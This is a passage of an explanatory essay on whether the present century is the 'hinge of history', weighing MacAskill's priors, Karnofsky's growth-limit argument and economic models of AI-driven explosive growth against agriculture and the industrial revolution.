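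This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. Nearly all of the 10% comes from the possibility that this century is the last, in which case it is the most influential remaining century only because there are no others. Parfit probably also believed that if humanity survives, people will have been right to see these centuries as decisive. The random-draw argument bears on that belief, but it can't show that the risk of extinction is low. A forecaster who thinks a particular virus has a 10% chance of killing everyone shouldn't lower that estimate just because billions of centuries would follow if it didn't.

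### The coincidence of being early

If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is about 1 in 10 trillion. Anyone who expects such a future must accept an enormous coincidence just to believe they live in the twenty-first century. If the million most influential people are all among those first 100 billion, a random early person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. Thirteen of its eighteen orders of magnitude come from being early, and only five come from being influential.

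Most people assume they live early in history, based on calendars, fossils and the absence of any galactic empire. If that evidence is good enough, the remaining improbability of living at the most important time is much easier to overcome. But the evidence doesn't show whether early people are the influential ones. A commenter on the 2019 post lists the possible explanations for our apparent position. We may be extremely lucky, early people may have no special influence, or we may not be early, either because the future is short or because we live in a simulation.

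In 2019, MacAskill made a separate argument from the possibility that we live in a simulation. Historians study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants might likewise simulate the most important period more often than others. Someone who seems to live in that period would then be more likely than other people to be simulated, and preventing extinction inside a simulation probably achieves much less. He was reluctant to rely on this argument and preferred the more ordinary explanation that some arguments for the hinge hypothesis are weak.

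Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits as an influence, replied that simulations would hardly change what people should do. Suppose the real people at the hinge affect $10^{60}$ future lives, while $10^{50}$ simulated copies affect only their own. The real people still have almost all the influence, so anyone unsure whether they are real should mostly act as if they are.

### Has influence been rising?

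MacAskill has another argument that doesn't depend on a prior. People's influence has increased over time, mainly because they have gained knowledge and better opportunities. Both will probably continue to improve, so people in the future, to whom we could pass our money, will probably have more influence than we do.

MacAskill compares the present with 1600. A well-educated European at that time believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew spontaneously in piles of straw. She knew nothing of asteroid collisions and could not have prevented one. She also probably accepted slavery and the torture of heretics, so she might have spent extra money in ways that made the future worse. Even in 1970, scientists had not yet thought of nuclear winter, and philosophers had barely begun to study the ethics of creating future people. MacAskill expects our descendants to find equally large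 gaps in our knowledge.

In 2019 MacAskill had claimed that someone in 1990 could not have known about risks from AI. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing and other founders of computer science had discussed them decades before 1990. MacAskill conceded that his claim was "probably just wrong", and the later paper mentions Turing.

Shulman's more important objection was that the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more per person than the next thousand. He thought 1960 was quite plausibly a much better time than 2019 for one more altruist to reduce long-run risks, because hardly anyone was trying. If he is right, each person's influence may already be falling as more people work on these risks. MacAskill agreed that small populations and the chance of an early lock-in were strong reasons to think earlier times matter more.

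Mogensen attacks the definition of influence that the argument relies on. Earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, so it is odd to say that influence keeps growing. MacAskill can say it because he counts only direct spending and excludes investment. But the line between the two is unclear. He treats recruiting more altruists as investment, yet seems to treat shaping a religion's values as direct spending. Investment also can't simply mean spending for distant benefits, because people who care most about the distant future want all their spending to have such benefits.

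MacAskill's comparison may also be the wrong one for a donor. Suppose that in 1900 a unit of money did 1 unit of good whether the donor spent or invested it, and that by 2000 it did 10 units either way. The influence of direct spending rose tenfold, but that is no reason to prefer investing. To show that waiting is better, one would have to compare spending with investing at each date.

The point about knowledge still has some merit. MacAskill gives the example of a donor who has a 60% chance of choosing correctly now and a successor who would have an 80% chance. If the opportunity is certain to remain, the donor should wait. But if there is only a 50% chance that it will remain, waiting succeeds 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), so acting now is better. Waiting is the better choice only if that chance is above 75%. A donor who expects someone to settle the matter soon, for example by building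 AI that nobody can later control, has much less reason to wait for wiser successors.

### Growth that cannot last

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky argues that the present would be unusual even if the hinge hypothesis were false. He says people may eventually build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Even if that takes 100,000 years, we would be among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy.

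He also argues that the economy is growing faster than it can for much longer. Growth of 2% a year sounds modest, but over 10,000 years it would multiply output by

$$1.02^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{86}$$

MacAskill, who traces the argument to Hanson, calculates that this would be $10^{19}$ times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. People could perhaps find ways to get more value from each atom, but surely not that much. Growth must therefore slow long before then. Ten thousand years is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years humans have existed, and shorter still compared with a billion-year future.

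MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. If the future depends on how people handle a few inventions, they are more likely to come across one when technology is advancing quickly. Even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in these 10,000 years.

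Getting from 10,000 years to this century takes a further step. The table divides the probability evenly over the whole period of fast growth.

| Length of the fast-growth period | This century's share if there is a 10% chance that the period contains the most important century | Share if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 5% |
| 500 years | 2% | 10% |

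All of these are well above the 0.01% that equal weights over 10,000 centuries would give, but this decade would get only a tenth of each figure. An economist in 1926 could have made the same argument about growth, and one in 2126 may be able to make it too. The limit shows that this period is unusual, but not when in it anything decisive will happen. Falling birth rates might also slow growth gradually, without any decisive moment.

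Much the same is true of everyone living on one planet. A single group can reach all of civilisation almost instantly, which will be impossible once people live around distant stars. But MacAskill thinks people may remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. He adds that rapid change could reduce the influence of people with long-term aims, because their plans are more likely to become obsolete.

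### MacAskill since 2025

The paper doesn't give MacAskill's own probability for the hypothesis, an omission that the forum post *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* calls a shame. In his 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability between 0.1% and 1% for this century, though he said the numbers felt "very made-up".

He has since come to believe that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods ever, according to the summary of a February 2025 interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*. 80,000 Hours titled one section of the transcript "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He thinks AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, and according to the summary, this will probably happen in three to seven years. He also thinks AGI could make it possible to preserve a set of goals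 indefinitely. The American founders died and left judges to reinterpret their constitution, whereas the owners of an AI system could keep exact copies of its goals and correct any errors.

He changed his mind more about the evidence than about the prior. Reaching even odds would take a Bayes factor of 99 from a prior of 1%, or 999 from a prior of 0.1%. The new claim is also weaker than the one he rejected, because a period can be among the most critical ever without being the most influential. His 2026 articles for Forethought, a research organisation, include proposals for an international AGI project and for a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress. These proposals fit the view that the next few years matter a great deal, but a person could sensibly hold that view based on a 10% chance that those years are decisive.

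## Would transformative AI make this the most consequential period?

Even if transformative AI arrives within a few decades, this would be the most consequential period in history only if it mattered more than the rise of farming, the industrial revolution and everything still to come.

### The rivals

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser looked for measures of human well-being with estimates going back to 1000 BC. He settled on life expectancy, output per head, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and war-making capacity, a proxy for technology in general. All six stayed nearly flat for more than 2,500 years and then turned sharply upward soon after 1800. He found no long-run data on happiness or social life.

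He mostly leaves out farming, because it began before written records. Adding rough estimates of world population allows a partial comparison.

| | From the start of farming to 1800 | 1800–1900 | 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Grew from a few million to about 900 million | Less than doubled | Almost quadrupled |
| Output per head (1990 dollars) | Mostly between $90 and $200 | More than tripled, to $679 | Rose almost tenfold, to $6,539 |
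| Life expectancy | Varied by perhaps 5 years | Rose by a few years | Rose by more than 30 years |

Farming easily ranks first if we count how many times the population multiplied. It barely changed the average person's living standards, and early farmers may well have been worse off than the foragers before them. The agricultural and industrial revolutions rank about equally on growth rates. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few hundred to reach 3%.

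The table also shows that most of the gains in income and life expectancy came after 1900, long after the first steam-powered factories. Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, argued in his 2005 book Creating the Twentieth Century that the years from 1867 to 1914 were the greatest technical break in history. In those years, inventors developed electricity grids, petrol engines and synthetic ammonia for fertiliser, and the next century depended on all three. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity and the combustion engine below the industrial revolution. But they define that revolution to include the self-sustaining growth that followed it, so they credit it with some of the effects of the inventions Smil describes.

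The ranking therefore depends partly on whether credit goes to the period when a trend started, when the key inventions were made, or when most people's lives changed. The same ambiguity would affect AI. If companies build transformative AI in the 2030s and most lives change in the 2070s, people could reasonably call either decade the most consequential.

Perhaps no single period stands out. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that on a graph of world output against its doubling time, the industrial revolution looks almost exactly on trend. AI Impacts calls this analysis "very crude", but if it is right, the revolution was part of a much longer acceleration.

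### Growth with AI workers

Output per head grew about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000. Another increase of that size would take about 175 years at rich countries' current growth rate of about 2% a year, but only about 13 years at 30% a year, which economists who study AI call explosive growth.

Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth. Until about 1880, growth sped up because more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. AI that could do any job would restore this loop, because companies could spend their output on building more AI workers. Davidson points out that many standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can fully replace people, including models designed to explain the steady growth of the past century.

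Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the condition for this. Suppose an economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and its research effort. Output then eventually grows by a factor of

$$2^{\beta} \times 2^{0.32}$$

The first part comes from the extra workers and machines. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling them doubles output with the same technology. The second part, 0.32, comes from research. It is estimated from American data and already allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. With $\beta$ at 1, output grows by a factor of 2.5, so the economy has more than twice as much to invest in the next doubling, and growth speeds up. Growth speeds up for any $\beta$ above 0.68. This doesn't happen today because nobody can double the number of human workers by investing more.

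Growth could become explosive even without new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing power of one human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, the same economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, although cheaper chips would help offset this.

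A similar condition applies to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency improvements to population growth, because they let the same computers run more AI researchers. Without these improvements, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and progress eventually slows, even if each researcher becomes more capable.

One common objection is that no large economy has ever grown at anything like 30% a year. Even China sustained only about 10% while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replies that in 1400, when the world economy grew at 0.3% a year, the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% growth. This is a good answer to the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect such growth. He gives more weight to a study by the economist William Nordhaus, who ran seven tests for early signs of explosive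 growth in American data. Five showed no movement towards it, and the other two suggested it would arrive around 2100. The data ended in 2014, before most of the recent progress in AI.

Physical limits would allow explosive growth to begin but would probably end it within a generation, unless people found ways to produce much more from the same land and energy. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of the world's habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu put humanity's energy use at 0.1% of the sunlight reaching Earth in one passage and 0.01% in another, so energy use could grow at least 1,000-fold. But at 30% a year, the economy would grow 100-fold in under 18 years and 1,000-fold in about 26.

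Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all work. They examined nine objections and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. These judgments are consistent with even odds overall because several small risks add up. If four independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be only a 52% chance that none of them did.

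### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth mostly point to weak links, tasks that machines cannot do well but that everything else depends on. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones also notes that we have not become 100 million times as productive, even though desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s.

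*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation has contributed to American growth. In a given task, machines' productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so an economy gains by automating tasks. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), this explains about half of past growth.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, but their results vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, though the post itself predicts at least 30%. If output per head grew by 13% a year, it would rise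 33-fold in about 29 years, as much as it did from 1800 to 2000.

A simple version of the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose AI makes some tasks practically free, a fraction $f$ of tasks still needs people, and tasks depend on each other moderately strongly (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Output then grows by a factor of $1/f$ if the amount of work on the remaining tasks stays the same, and by $1/f^2$ if everyone whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones.

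| Tasks that still need people | Growth in output if workers stay put | If workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so the first row shows roughly what would happen if software became free and unlimited. Jones can be right that this would make people only slightly richer, and Erdil and Besiroglu can also be right that automating 90% of tasks might raise output 100-fold. They disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon.

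The table also shows that most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Automating the first half of all tasks at most quadruples output, but reducing the share of tasks not yet automated from 10% to 1% raises it by another factor of 10 to 100. Economic growth could therefore look fairly normal until late in the process. Slow growth in the early 2030s would be only weak evidence against a coming explosion.

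*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be people checking AI's work, and that this would hold back growth even if AI did 99% of everything else. But in the simple model, the remaining 1% would allow output to grow at least 100-fold. A better objection is that AI work may be far from free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. The change could also be slow, since a 100-fold increase over 50 years is less than 10% a year. That is well below explosive growth, but faster than anything in the industrial revolution. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

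Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists scenarios from 0.12% a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30% or more, from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Much of this gap exists because the forecasters have different technologies in mind. Acemoglu expects AI to keep struggling with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success, while Aschenbrenner expects it to do almost everything.

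### From the laboratory to the economy

Even very capable AI has to reach hospitals, factories and offices before it can change how most people live. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work. The last stage is usually slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

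The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after companies had built new factories in which each machine had its own motor. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at a similar stage.

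Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up its own adoption, for example by redesigning a company's procedures. A more basic difference is that a motor could never do a worker's whole job. An AI that could do everything a remote accountant does could take over the job as it stands, leaving the company much less to rebuild. New companies could also start with AI workers and take customers from older ones. This argument is weaker for work where the law requires a person to take responsibility, such as prescribing drugs.

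The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns AI that cannot yet do whole jobs. Companies' spending on AI is growing rapidly, but OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the longer research tasks its staff gave them, and no model that Epoch AI tested could match an employee. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits these systems well. But small effects on output or employment in 2026 would be little evidence about AI that could completely replace an employee, because both sides expect small effects from AI that can't.

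Governments could also slow adoption, though history suggests they would struggle to stop it for long. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery to keep its industrial methods to itself. Erdil and Besiroglu report that from the 1780s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and that by the 1840s the government had given up. AI may be easier to control while it requires enormous data centres, but less so as better algorithms make it cheaper.

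### Decisive without fast growth

A period can decide the future without explosive economic growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's view that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". If that happened, people could not have foreseen it from economic statistics, and no later period could matter more because human history would have ended.

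Past disasters have not had permanent effects on this scale. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and that the First World War and the 1918 flu together killed about 4.1%. None of the deadliest events in recorded history reversed the long-run trend in any of his measures. He would start to seriously worry about a lasting reversal if a disaster killed 15% of the world's population within three decades, though this threshold is a guess. He adds that a worldwide authoritarian government could have a similar effect with far fewer deaths.

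Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" if no group could reverse it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. A small group that used AI to take lasting control could cause such a change even if most people's incomes stayed the same. AI could also make that control last longer, since it could monitor opponents and enforce orders without soldiers who might refuse.

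How much this matters depends on how long the control would last. A regime with a 10% chance of falling in each century would last ten centuries on average, which would be terrible but not permanent. If AI reduced that chance to 0.1%, the average would be 1,000 centuries, roughly ten times as long as people have farmed. The claim that AI could settle the future permanently therefore depends on a very low rate of collapse, and no regime has lasted long enough to test whether such a rate is possible.

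Weak links may also make such outcomes more likely before growth speeds up, because production needs every link to work while an attacker needs to break only one. In Jones's example, someone uses an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The same AI might add little to economic growth, because much other work would still depend on people.

### Why a later period could matter more

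Unless AI causes extinction or permanently fixes the course of the future, later generations will make important choices too. The first people to settle other star systems might decide who controls resources millions of times greater than Earth's. A group that took control in the 2030s might lose it in the 2300s, and the new arrangement could last much longer. A later technology could also be more dangerous than AI.

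Earlier periods could also be called the most consequential. Industry depended on farming, and AI depends on industry. If a period gets credit for everything it made possible, the earliest step will always rank first. Farming's claim is arguably weaker because people in several parts of the world invented it independently, so it would probably have arisen whatever any one group did. But the same could be true of AI, since several companies are close behind one another. Their choices may matter more for how AI turns out than for whether it arrives.

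### A chain of probabilities

The claim that AI makes this the most consequential period combines several uncertain claims, and their probabilities multiply. The numbers here are invented to show how this works:

- There is a 50% chance that by 2040 AI can do nearly all cognitive work.
- If it can, there is a 60% chance that it leads to change on the scale of the industrial revolution, for better or worse.
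- If both happen, there is a 30% chance that no other period, past or future, matters more.

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

The result is 9%, even though the first two claims each have at least a 50% chance of being true. A weaker version of the last claim is that this is among the few most consequential periods. That is much easier to believe if the first two claims are true, because the period would already rank with the industrial revolution. If we give the weaker claim an 80% chance in that case, the result rises to 24%.

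| | The most consequential | Among the few most consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9% | 24% |
| Change on an industrial scale has a 30% chance, not 60% | 4.5% | 12% |
| AI by 2040 is certain | 18% | 48% |
| AI by 2040 and change on an industrial scale are both certain | 30% | 80% |

Even a perfect forecast of AI would therefore leave the stronger claim at 30%, because that claim depends on a comparison with every other period. The 30% is also the hardest of the three numbers to defend. Someone who gives more weight to the low prior for any one century might choose 3%, which would reduce the 9% to 0.9%.

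Each probability has to assume the earlier claims are true. For example, a person might give industrial-scale change only a 35% chance overall because she doubts AI will be capable enough by 2040. If she used that 35% as the second probability, she would count the same doubt twice.

The 9% also covers only part of the probability that this is the most consequential period. It leaves out the possibility that AI reaches this level in 2050, which many people would still count as part of the same period. It also leaves out the possibility that less capable AI causes a catastrophe, and dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics that could make these years decisive without AI.
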